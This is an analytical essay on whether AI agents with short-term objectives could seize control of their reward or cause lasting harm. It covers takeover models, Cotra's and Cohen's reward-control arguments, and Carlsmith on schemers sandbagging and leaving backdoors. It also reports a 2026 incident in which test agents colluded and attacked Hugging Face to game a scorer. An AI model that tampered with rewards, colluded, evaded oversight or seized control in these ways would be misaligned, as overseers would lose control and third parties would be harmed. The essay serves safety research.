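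The research group AI Impacts connects their argument to how much room there is for improvement above human skill. If humans with narrow AI are already near the ceiling on many of the skills that matter in a takeover, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over them. But Grace notes that competitive tasks can keep rewarding extra skill after other tasks have stopped, because the result depends on being better than one's opponent.

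### Swedish chief executives

Barak and Edelman also draw evidence from a study of Swedish men that matched army entrance test scores with later careers. Medical doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

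That doesn't follow, because a job can reward other traits as well as intelligence. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence. The top 0.1% of candidates would then average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more of it would make each of them better at the job. Executives also need years of experience, and boards don't always choose the best candidate. There is even a hint of the opposite in the Swedish figures, where chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, less than half as much as those who ran the large firms.

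It is hard to infer anything from these data about an agent far outside the human range. One of the essay's authors has since agreed that this may be the essay's weakest point, but said that better evidence on intelligence and long-term strategy is very hard to find. He also suggested that even if smarter executives would do better, good short-term AI could make up the difference. That may be true, but the argument then depends again on how good the humans' AI is.

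### What has changed since 2022

The essay's remaining reasons concern how developers train AI. In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances came from other methods. This is out of date. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 owed much of their skill in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, which is now a normal part of training a leading model.

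They also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after H actions, and each action has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The agent reaches the reward with probability

(1 − q)^H.

An agent with a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake on each action (q = 5%) gets through ten actions about 60% of the time but through a hundred only 0.6% of the time, so training on long tasks has almost no successes to reward. A model that has already learned a great deal from text starts reinforcement learning with a lower q. At q = 0.5%, it gets through a hundred actions 61% of the time, about as often as the agent with q = 5% gets through ten.

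The chess program AlphaZero could also return to an earlier position and try a different move, an advantage that Barak and Edelman thought the real world lacked. Developers can now do much the same for programming by giving a model a fresh copy of the same code as often as they like, but they can't replay a company's next ten years. Their objection is therefore much weaker for software, though it still mostly holds for corporate strategy.

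One of the essay's examples has dated as well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned by predicting the next word or word fragment in human writing. Once a text has repeated "blah" about ten times, another "blah" is almost certain. A model trained to maximize its total score over a long passage might therefore make a few bad predictions and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately. Reinforcement learning often scores a whole answer or a finished task instead, so a model can learn to take a step that looks poor at first but leads to a better result. Barak and Edelman's reasoning still holds between tasks. If training scores each programming job separately, the model gets no direct reward for spoiling today's job to make next week's easier.

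Most of this training is still short-term by their own broad definition, because it rewards finished work that someone or something can check. So they were largely right that developers would build powerful AI with short-term objectives. But such a system can still learn about the long term. Language models have learned a fair amount about how companies fail and how wars start, even though much of their training consisted of predicting the next word. And much of what looks like long-range planning is made up of short pieces of reasoning about distant events. An AI that had never practised on ten-year tasks would be a less skilful strategist, but it could still have a ten-year goal.

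Barak and Edelman hope that developers could, if necessary, extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program with many hand-written parts that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and then beat programs trained by reinforcement learning. But borrowing an idea from a system is very different from removing its long-term goals and keeping its abilities. Critics don't see how such a removal would work even in principle, and one of the authors agrees that it is probably extremely hard.

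### Whose side is the short-term AI on?

Even if short-term AI is as powerful as long-term AI, equal tools don't guarantee that people stay in control, because an attacker can still win where attacking is easier than defending. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made the related point that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists.

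Barak and Edelman put much of their hope in prevention. For example, humans with good short-term AI could write far more software with a mathematical proof of its security, which would protect them against both human criminals and rogue AI. Even critics of their essay think that defenders could eventually win in computer security, but they worry more about targets that are harder to secure than software.

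They also worry about the defenders' AI. If AI systems are superhuman at short tasks, people will need other AI systems to watch and contain them. The human firm in the thought experiment then depends on AI engineers, advisers and guards that its managers can't fully check. If these systems are on the humans' side, Barak and Edelman's argument is strong. If the same training flaw affects many of them, they may help the long-term AI instead.

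Short-term systems could join a rebellion with a long-term purpose without sharing that purpose, if taking part brought each of them a high reward now. Some might also have acquired long-term goals from short-term training, which critics of the essay think could happen in at least two ways. But a rebellion takes coordination, which is hard for any large group and harder in secret. Coordination might be easier for copies of one model than for people, since the copies have so much in common.

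It is also unclear what the human adds to the team, since the long-term AI can use the same short-term tools as its opponents. Grace thinks an agent would still have some advantages over a person with a tool. The agent can consider the final goal at every step, whereas a tool may be given only its own part of the job, and the agent doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. She expects the lost time to matter mostly in brief, fast tasks and very little in a single large decision. Chess is a less reassuring precedent. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had become superfluous. Barak and Edelman would answer that chess is far more predictable than business. That reply is fair for strategy but weaker for anything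 that happens too fast for people to follow.

### Choosing a simpler plan

One commenter on the essay tried to reconstruct how Yudkowsky would respond to it. In this reconstruction, even if a superintelligence were no better at complicated long-term planning than humans with narrow AI, it would choose a simple, short plan that used the skills in which it did have an advantage. For example, it could break into computer networks and hide its code on as many machines as possible, and by the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to remove it.

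The claim about chaos doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how far ahead an agent can usefully plan, and a plan that takes a weekend needs only a weekend's foresight, whatever the agent wants to do afterwards. The superintelligence in this example might still want something decades away, so the example doesn't show that long-term goals are unnecessary. But a goal due on Monday could be reason enough to carry out such a short plan, if the extra machines helped the agent achieve the goal by then.

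## Could a short-horizon agent seize control within one episode?

An agent with a short-term goal has reason to seize control only if the takeover would be fast and likely to work, and if the agent would do noticeably worse by just carrying out its task. Most agents don't meet these conditions. The argument that optimization strength is enough to make an agent dangerous depends on the claim that a sufficiently strong agent would meet them, even if it wanted nothing beyond the current episode.

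### Why fitness-seekers look safer

Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in May 2026 about fitness-seekers, AIs that aim to do well in training or selection. Mallen first gives reasons to fear them less than a *schemer*, an AI that fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later for a long-term goal.

Fitness-seekers lack ambition, since most of them want things that people can provide without giving up anything important. An AI that wants a grader to give its code full marks, for example, only wants a number. Fitness-seekers are also selfish. An on-episode reward-seeker gains nothing when another copy of the same model earns reward, and it would report that copy's cheating if reporting earned it more reward. Fitness-seekers are also likely to be noticed, because they can only score well in the current episode and so can't wait for a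 better moment to act. Many of them don't care whether someone catches them next week. One that is about to fail a task might try something blatant in the last few minutes.

These properties are least true of fitness-seekers that want developers to choose them for deployment. Such an AI has to keep looking good to developers, may hide other copies' misbehaviour to protect the model's reputation, and may want a share of the most important work, which is a bigger concession for people to make than a high mark.

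Mallen doesn't expect any of this to hold once AI systems are far more capable. An AI that could overpower the people who score it might find it more reliable to take a high score by force and then guard it than to earn it. Mallen calls this *outcome enforcement*. Even an AI with a modest goal might prefer not to depend on people, because they make mistakes, change their minds, and might lose power to someone else in the upheaval that advanced AI brings.

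Noticing the problem early may not help much either. Developers in a race might train against each instance of bad behaviour, which removes the cheating they can see but may leave an AI that cheats more carefully. Some of the AIs that survive this process could have acquired longer-term goals.

Mallen has doubts about the argument too. Reward in one episode is a small goal and may not directly motivate an AI to take over the world. AIs able to take over may also no longer be fitness-seekers. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers could lead to disaster in four ways. Outcome enforcement needs the most capability of the four, and the others include shoddy work that merely looks good.

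### Taking charge of the reward

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagined a company called Magma that trains a system called Alex to do scientific research on an ordinary computer. Human judges reward the behaviour they like. The training objective is short-term by design, pushing Alex to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards up to the end of the current episode.

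In the laboratory, Alex gets the most reward by mostly giving the judges what they want and deceiving them where they can't tell. Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands of copies or more. The copies do research much faster than people can, and some of that research goes into better chips and more copies. Change becomes too fast for Magma's staff to follow. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits.

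If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could give itself the maximum every time. People can't do that for it, because training works only if better work earns more reward, and because judges sometimes make mistakes. Alex's chances of a successful takeover rise as its copies improve. At some point, attempting a takeover has a higher expected reward than continuing to please the judges.

Cotra thinks this conclusion holds for most interpretations of "reward". If Alex wants a high number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre and edit the number. If it wants certain people to enter the number, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it could show them fake logs and reports. Punishing failed attempts would teach Alex to avoid attempts that people can punish, but it would still gain from a coup that was over before the engineers could change any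 rewards.

Cotra offers this as a conditional argument and isn't confident even in that. It assumes that Magma races ahead with only basic safety measures, and that its training method can produce systems able to defeat humanity. The argument also has a gap concerning the planning horizon. Cotra describes Alex as gaining permanent power over its future rewards, but an on-episode reward-seeker doesn't value rewards in later episodes. If the episode ends at five o'clock, Alex needs control of its score only until then, but it must gain control early enough to make up for any reward it lost in the attempt.

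*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more formal argument for why an agent would try to control its reward. Suppose the staff of a waterworks press a key to reward an agent whenever the water is clean. The agent can form two hypotheses about its goal: that clean water produces reward, or that the keypress does. The hypotheses make different predictions only if somebody presses the key while the water is dirty, and then the reward still arrives. No observation can refute the keypress hypothesis. An agent that tests the two will therefore learn to try to control the key, and anyone who might take it away becomes an obstacle.

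The argument needs six assumptions, several of them about the agent's strength. The agent has to form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. It has to understand what it could gain by testing them, lose little by doing so, and have no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers meant. Its actions have to be varied enough to include some way of interfering. It also has to be likely to beat weaker players at any winnable game. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares people competing with the agent to someone playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. It adds that the assumption about actions fails for an AI that can do only a few simple things, though access to the internet would change that.

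Critics of this argument doubt that a successful agent has to aim at reward. A chess program can collect every available reward just by trying to win. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a companion essay to the paper, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to find out what earns points and then do more of it, and Cohen argues that an agent with this strategy would discover that the strategy works elsewhere too. The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to work out where its reward comes from. It is weaker evidence that the agent would use this ability on the scoring computer while doing a job it already understood.

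Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to build something stronger. The essay also limits its argument to agents that plan over the long term. It exempts proposals for myopic agents from its criticism of other safety research, and the paper lists myopia as a possible way to avoid the problem, though with concerns.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an agent that takes over the world and neutralizes everyone who might stop it, so that it can give itself maximal reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which summarizes the 2022 paper, describes such an agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving them none for growing food. A short-horizon agent can also have a motive to control its reward, but whether it acts on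 that motive depends on how long control takes to gain and how much reward it adds.

### A model of seizing control

The following simple model illustrates that trade-off and is not a published result. An agent has T steps until its deadline. If it cooperates, it earns a reward of r per step, where the maximum reward per step is 1. If it tries to seize control, it earns nothing for the first k steps. With probability p it succeeds and earns 1 on every remaining step. If it fails, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

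Cooperation is worth rT and an attempt is worth p(T − k), so the attempt pays if

p(T − k) > rT.

This is possible only if p is greater than r, and then the agent needs

T > pk/(p − r).

The earlier example of a year-long takeover is the special case in which success is certain.

An agent with no deadline but a discount factor γ faces a similar choice. Cooperation is worth r/(1 − γ), an attempt is worth pγ^k/(1 − γ), and the attempt pays if

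pγ^k > r.

| Reward for cooperating (r) | Chance of success (p) | Steps to seize control (k) | Seizing pays if T is above | With discounting, it pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.871 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 | never | never |

A stronger agent needs a shorter horizon to gain from taking control. An agent that earns half the possible reward and needs 50 steps to take control must have more than 100 steps left to gain from doing so. If it becomes ten times faster, it needs only a little over ten. With discounting, the effective horizon it needs falls from about 73 steps to about eight.

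If the agent already earns 0.95 per step, it gives up 4.75 in reward during the five steps it spends on the takeover. Afterwards it earns only 0.05 more per step than before, so it needs another 95 steps to make up the loss. If its chance of success is 90%, even an instant takeover would lower its expected reward, however long its horizon.

The same formula applies to the system described at the start, whose goals all concern the next hour. Suppose it has a fixed deadline and could take control in ten minutes, leaving fifty minutes to benefit. Seizing control is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 1.2 times the share of the possible reward it would get by cooperating. If it would get half the reward by cooperating, it needs a chance above 60%. If it would get 80%, it needs a chance above 96%. If it would get 90%, it would need more than 108%, which is impossible, so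 it cooperates however strong its position is. But if it could take control in one minute, a chance of about 92% would be enough even in that last case.

A stronger agent may also be better at its job, which raises r and makes seizing control less attractive. The net effect depends on how developers set the reward. If they keep giving the agent the same tasks, it will soon earn nearly the maximum reward. If they give it harder tasks as it improves, as Cotra expects, r can stay at 0.5 while k falls and p rises.

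### What the model leaves out

The model rewards the agent at every step, but graders often give a single score for finished work. In that case the agent loses no reward during the takeover, as long as it controls the score by the time the score is given. Takeover is then worthwhile whenever p is greater than r and k is smaller than T. With r at 0.95, certain success and a five-step takeover, any deadline after step five is late enough, whereas the threshold with per-step rewards was 100 steps. Since much of the training of current AI models scores whole answers or finished tasks, the table may make short horizons look safer than they are.

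The result also depends on the assumption that the agent gets no reward after a failed attempt. Suppose people instead stop the attempt and send the agent back to work, where it earns 0.8 on each remaining step. An agent with a 90% chance of success then expects 0.98 per step after the attempt, compared with 0.95 for cooperating, so seizing control gives a higher expected total if it has more than 163 steps. A negative reward for failure would make an attempt less attractive, provided that people can apply it before the deadline.

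More importantly, the model doesn't specify what the agent seizes. Changing a file that holds test results takes fewer steps than defeating an army and is more likely to work. An agent that wants a high score in this episode would usually choose the smallest intervention that secured it. This is reward hacking, and people can often repair the damage the next day. The agent has a reason to overpower people only if they would otherwise undo its work before the episode ends. So a short-horizon agent could seize *something* under conditions that are much easier to meet than those for catastrophe.

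The agent in the model also has no scruples and no rivals. Thorstad's objection that agents can value other things besides their main goal applies to the lack of scruples. Some critics of takeover arguments think AI systems won't go suddenly from powerless to unstoppable, and that there may be a long period when they do better by bargaining with people and each other. Bargaining would raise r, and rivals who resisted a takeover would lower p. This is a good reply for that period, but it fails if one system, or one group of copies, gets far enough ahead of everyone else.

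### How much safer than a schemer?

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that an on-episode reward-seeker would probably try to take control of its reward if it could, but he still finds schemers considerably scarier. He is thinking mainly of the first AI systems of roughly human ability, which might not yet be able to escape control but could do a great deal of valuable safety research.

One of his reasons is that an episode may end before a takeover is possible. Suppose no AI will be able to take over for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that (T < k in the model) has no reason to prepare for a takeover or to help anyone else prepare. If it learns that other AIs are planning one, and exposing them earns reward in the current episode, it will expose them. A schemer with a long-term goal, however, can start preparing today.

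The difference also affects what developers can learn from testing. Carlsmith describes an "honest test", in which developers offer an AI real reward for bad behaviour and give it good evidence that the offer is real. For example, they might let it control the whole process that scores its episode and see whether it gives itself the maximum score. A reward-seeker takes the offer because it only wants reward now. A schemer might refuse, because the developers don't know what it wants and so don't know what to offer, and because it might expect to get much more later by continuing to behave well. A reward-seeker does best by revealing its goal, so the test isn't a trap, but the AI has to believe the developers.

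Reward-seekers should reveal their abilities for the same reason. Carlsmith imagines developers who want to know whether an AI can hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They couldn't do this themselves, but they can check the screen. If they reward success, a reward-seeker does its best. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its abilities, or leave a hidden weakness in the company's code for a later escape. Either tactic risks exposure, and Carlsmith notes that very cautious schemers might behave much like reward-seekers while people were still in control.

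Honest tests would be more useful if developers could also tell how far a model's good behaviour depended on reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this. The paper starts from the problem that a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. In an older experiment, for example, an agent collected the coin in a game level only because it had learned to run to the right, and the coin was always at the right-hand end.

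Carlsmith's last reason is that a short horizon tends to make goals more modest. An AI that has to make between three and five paperclips by five o'clock can get more than 99% of the available value without harming anyone, unlike an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible throughout all of time. But he doesn't claim that modest goals are always safe. A strong enough optimizer with a maths problem to solve might take over huge amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly. In the model, such an agent has an r of, say, 0.999. To gain from a takeover when it is rewarded at every step, it would need a horizon about a thousand times as long as the takeover, even if success was certain, but with a single score at the end it would need only a chance of success above 99.9%.

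This is consistent with outcome enforcement. Carlsmith compares two kinds of AI at a stage when neither can easily take over, and his reasons for preferring the reward-seeker are strong at that stage. They depend on a takeover taking longer than one episode, or on people being able to keep the reward process out of the AI's reach. A much stronger agent could complete a takeover within one episode and gain control of the reward process.

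### Many copies and longer episodes

Suppose a takeover needs three weeks of work and each agent's episode lasts one day. The work would have to pass through 21 episodes, and only the last agent would collect any reward from it. The other twenty would each give up a day's reward for nothing, so on-episode reward-seekers won't cooperate. Mallen points out that even a single agent has a version of this problem. If it secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself, the copy can probably tell that nobody will score it, so it isn't clear why it would help the original.

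Copies that run at the same time are a bigger worry. If the work can be divided up, 21 copies might finish it within one day and all raise their scores. In the model, adding copies shortens k, but it also adds agents that could report the plan. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, a hundred copies would keep the secret 37% of the time and a thousand almost never would. But copies of one model are not independent, because they are likely to make the same decision when they see the same evidence. Either many would report the plan or perhaps none would. Developers can push them towards reporting by rewarding it well.

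An AI with larger ambitions could also recruit the others by promising them reward. Mallen argues that this promise becomes believable once a takeover looks feasible, because whoever wins would need almost no resources to hand out high scores. With a hard cut-off, each helper must still receive its reward before its episode ends, unless it cares about a score that someone can change afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* speculates that AIs that care about reward at later dates might behave like schemers because they would expect future AIs to take over and reward everyone who had contributed.

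Much therefore depends on what exactly the AI counts as its reward. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants the score recorded for its episode never to be edited. The task might last ten minutes, but the AI would need to protect the score indefinitely, which gives it a reason to gain power and keep it. Developers could accidentally create this kind of goal if they often corrected old scores. This AI isn't myopic in the sense used here, even though every score it receives is for a short task.

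Developers also choose how long an episode is, and they have an incentive to choose longer ones for useful work. An AI that gets one score for a six-month research project has six months to take control and benefit from it. Mallen suggests dividing such projects up. A company could ask many separate agents to each improve one part of the training process with a small budget, instead of asking one AI to advance the whole frontier of AI capabilities. This lowers T and gives the agents separate interests, but it also makes it harder for them to work well together.

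Continuing to train the AI while it is in use can undo this separation. If a company scores each action by how much it contributes to the success of the whole deployment, the AI may come to treat the deployment as a single episode. Its copies would then share a goal and have a longer deadline. A short task therefore makes an agent short-sighted only if the score is settled when the task ends and is separate from the scores of other tasks.

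### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent seizes control only when p is greater than r, developers can try to raise r. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues for raising it when an AI's unintended wishes are easy to grant. If the AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers can have the grader do that without changing the deployed model. Mallen suggests offering AIs most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. The agent would then have much more to lose from trying to seize control and very little to gain.

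Cotra points out that training can't always give the maximum reward, because an agent needs to get more for better work. Developers can keep scores informative during training and give generous rewards afterwards. This doesn't work if they keep training the model on its everyday work, since giving full marks for everything would then teach it nothing. Generosity may also make an agent less useful if reward was its only reason to try hard.

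Rewarding an agent works well if it is only moderately strong. If it receives 0.99 per step and has a 90% chance of taking control, no horizon is long enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The margin is small against a much stronger agent. If the chance is 99.9% and takeover takes five steps, the attempt is worthwhile when the deadline is more than 555 steps away. An agent that acts once a second takes 555 steps in less than ten minutes. This agrees with the same article's view that satisfying AIs cheaply does not scale to systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

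Developers could try to close the gap by giving the agent the full reward of 1 per step, the most it can get in the model. But the agent decides based on the reward it expects, and it might think there is a 1% chance that people will break their promise, make a mistake or lose control of the company, which would bring r back to 0.99. Keeping promises to AI systems can raise r, and Mallen warns that they may stop believing a developer's offers if it lies to them about rewards. Honesty can't remove the chance of a mistake, though, or of someone else taking over the company. A short horizon reduces these risks because less can go wrong in an hour than in a decade. An agent that cares only about the next hour therefore has less reason to take its reward by force than one that needs people to keep rewarding it for years.

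## Can short-horizon optimization do lasting harm without seeking control?

An agent that already gets nearly everything it wants has little reason to seize control, but it can still do lasting harm in the course of its work. If its objective ignores everything after the episode ends, it has no motive to gather power for later or to avoid damage that arrives later.

Suppose a myopic agent has two ways to finish a job. One scores 10 and does no harm afterwards. The other scores 10.1 and does an amount of harm D on the day after the agent's deadline. The agent only compares 10 with 10.1, so it takes the second action whether D is 1 or a billion. An agent with a discount factor gives the later harm some weight. If it counts the harm as a loss, and the harm arrives n steps from now, it takes the second action only when

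γⁿD < 0.1.

An agent with γ = 0.9 will accept up to about 3,800 units of harm 100 steps away in return for the extra 0.1, while an agent with γ = 0.99 will accept no more than 0.27.

A long horizon helps prevent lasting harm only if the agent has some reason to care about the harm. A timber company that plans fifty years ahead will protect its own forest from fire because it wants to sell the trees. It may not care about its neighbour's forest, but it will still be careful there if the neighbour could sue. Far-sighted agents often have such selfish reasons to be careful, but a myopic agent doesn't because the lawsuit would come after its deadline.

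People could also penalize the second action. But a myopic agent responds only to penalties that arrive before its deadline, so whoever sets the penalty has to foresee the harm rather than wait to observe it.

### Searching harder

None of this makes harm likely. An agent that gives no weight to later damage isn't trying to cause it, and most ways of doing most jobs are harmless. How often the agent picks a harmful way can depend on how hard it searches.

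Suppose one available option in 1,000 does lasting harm, and every harmful option outscores every harmless one. The agent draws N options at random and takes the best it finds. It ends up with a harmful option with probability

1 − 0.999^N.

An agent that picks the best of N random options typically gets one in about the top 1/N of all possible options, so its optimization strength is about log₂ N bits.

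| Options searched | Approximate strength | Chance of choosing a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 63% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | more than 99.99% |

The horizon is the same in every row. The weak agent is safe mostly because it rarely finds the harmful options, which the strong agent finds almost every time.

This result depends on the assumption that harmful options score highest. If harm is unrelated to score, the chance of harm stays at one in 1,000 however many options the agent searches. If harmful options score well but not best, a strong search can make harm less likely. For example, if every harmful option scores 90 and harmless ones are spread evenly between 0 and 100, an agent that takes the first option it sees does harm 0.1% of the time. With ten options the figure rises to about 0.4%, but with a hundred it falls to about three in a million,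 because the agent nearly always finds a harmless option that scores above 90.

Harm often raises an agent's score when the score leaves out something that takes effort to protect. For example, if developers score an agent only on how fast a program runs, the agent can gain by removing the checks that stop the program from corrupting files. Cheating is most certain to raise the expected score when nobody can do the task honestly, because every permitted option then fails and any cheat with some chance of working does better.

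### Recommender systems

A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products someone sees, can change what people like even if it is optimized only for their next click. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two recommenders on simulated users. The myopic one maximized engagement at the current step, and the long-horizon one maximized engagement over the whole interaction.

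At each step, the recommender offered a selection of items and the user picked one, usually one that suited their current preferences. Those preferences then shifted slightly towards ones that the user expected future selections to satisfy more easily. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly and therefore engaged more, so a recommender could increase engagement by leading people towards those preferences.

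Carroll and colleagues measured engagement by users' preferences at the time. They then rescored the same items by users' initial preferences, and again by the preferences users would have developed if they had seen random selections. They also trained versions of both systems to do well on all three measures. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, all three measures | Long-horizon, all three measures |
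|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random selections | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system that pursued only engagement got the most of it, but its users ended up choosing items that their earlier selves would, on balance, not have valued. This supports the view that a longer horizon makes things worse. The myopic system also did harm, pushing users in the same direction but less strongly, while users who saw random selections tended to drift the other way. The myopic system changed people's preferences without planning to, by showing them what they would engage with at the time.

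The last two columns reverse the order. When the goal included the users' earlier preferences, the long-horizon system did best because it could plan ahead to avoid shifting them. The myopic system had the same goal but could only choose what looked best at the current step. In this experiment, whether a longer horizon helped or harmed users depended on the goal.

These users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. Real users may change in other ways. The experiment shows that a myopic recommender can cause unwanted shifts, but we can infer little about any real website from the sizes of the effects.

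### Predictions that come true

A system can also do harm through its answers alone. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts his example of a bank run, in which depositors wrongly think that a sound bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

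Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a machine whose only job is to predict accurately. Such a machine could reduce its errors by learning more about the world, or by making predictions that change the world into something easier to predict.

Merton's bank shows how this could work. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if the machine forecasts 10%, but a forecast of 95% would frighten so many depositors that the chance would rise to 95%. Either forecast would be correct once made. Forecasts are often scored by squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. The expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the high one. A machine that looks only one month ahead and picks the forecast with the lower expected error would therefore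 choose 95% and probably cause the bank to fail, without trying to get the bank's money.

Optimization strength matters because the machine has to predict how depositors will react. But it also has to choose its forecast for the effects it will have, and it isn't clear that a prediction machine would do so. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) replied to Demski by describing a machine that treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. Such a machine could have a complete model of bank runs without taking into account that its own forecast might start one.

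If developers train a forecasting model only on old records, its forecasts can't have affected the outcomes in those records, so training never rewards it for influencing anything. This is a good reason to doubt that self-fulfilling forecasts would appear by default. The reason is weaker if developers keep training the model on events that happen after it publishes its forecasts, because a frightening forecast that comes true then counts as a success, even if the fear it caused made it come true.

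Some predictions fulfil themselves even though they weren't chosen for their effects. Legal scholars have complained that a low automated credit score makes a person's next loan more expensive and so makes default more likely. The harm comes from how lenders use the score. A strong optimizer would add to this problem if it searched for self-fulfilling forecasts and selected them over equally correct forecasts that do no damage.

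### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented real case began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and had to exploit a particular known weakness in a program to pass. Instead, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

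Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. This fits the search example, in which the optimizer gains most from harm when every permitted option fails. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part if it let them reason for longer. That fits the example too, although an agent that runs for longer also has more time to come across the others' messages.

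Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, but they didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The system labeled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score them or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts the agents were reward hacking, and neither describes them as wanting to hurt Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

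The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, there was no such check. The agents attacked a company to get around it even though they had already worked out answers that would have passed.

The attack still did real damage. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live service, gained the equivalent of administrator access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got access to passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and OpenAI had to rebuild parts of it.

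Some evidence suggests that these agents had short-term goals. Their attempts to get past security checks looked short-sighted and mostly served their next move. One agent devised a risky experiment on the scorer, then abandoned it because the agent might have lost its task. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, so wanting to pass a test was apparently enough to make access to more computers attractive.

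But other agents went ahead with experiments like this one. Some of them ended their own runs to get information that only the remaining agents could use, and 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. An on-episode reward-seeker wouldn't do that. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed their own tasks, so they had little to lose, but at least one still had a very large budget left and hesitated before giving it up. OpenAI also suggests that the habit of cooperating probably carried over from training its models to work with helper agents. So the incident is good evidence that agents with modest, near-term aims can do serious harm, but weaker evidence about agents that care strictly about their own episode.

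Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and that none of the agents tried to alert a human. OpenAI had run the agents without the protections it uses in its products. In early experiments, adding the usual product software and instructions made agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These instructions give an agent a reason within the task to follow the rules, without changing how far ahead its goals reach.

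### Work that only looks good

Mallen describes a harm called "Potemkin work", which is much harder to see than the damage at Hugging Face, which was obvious once people looked. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check, so if checks are poor, its work can look excellent but be worth very little.

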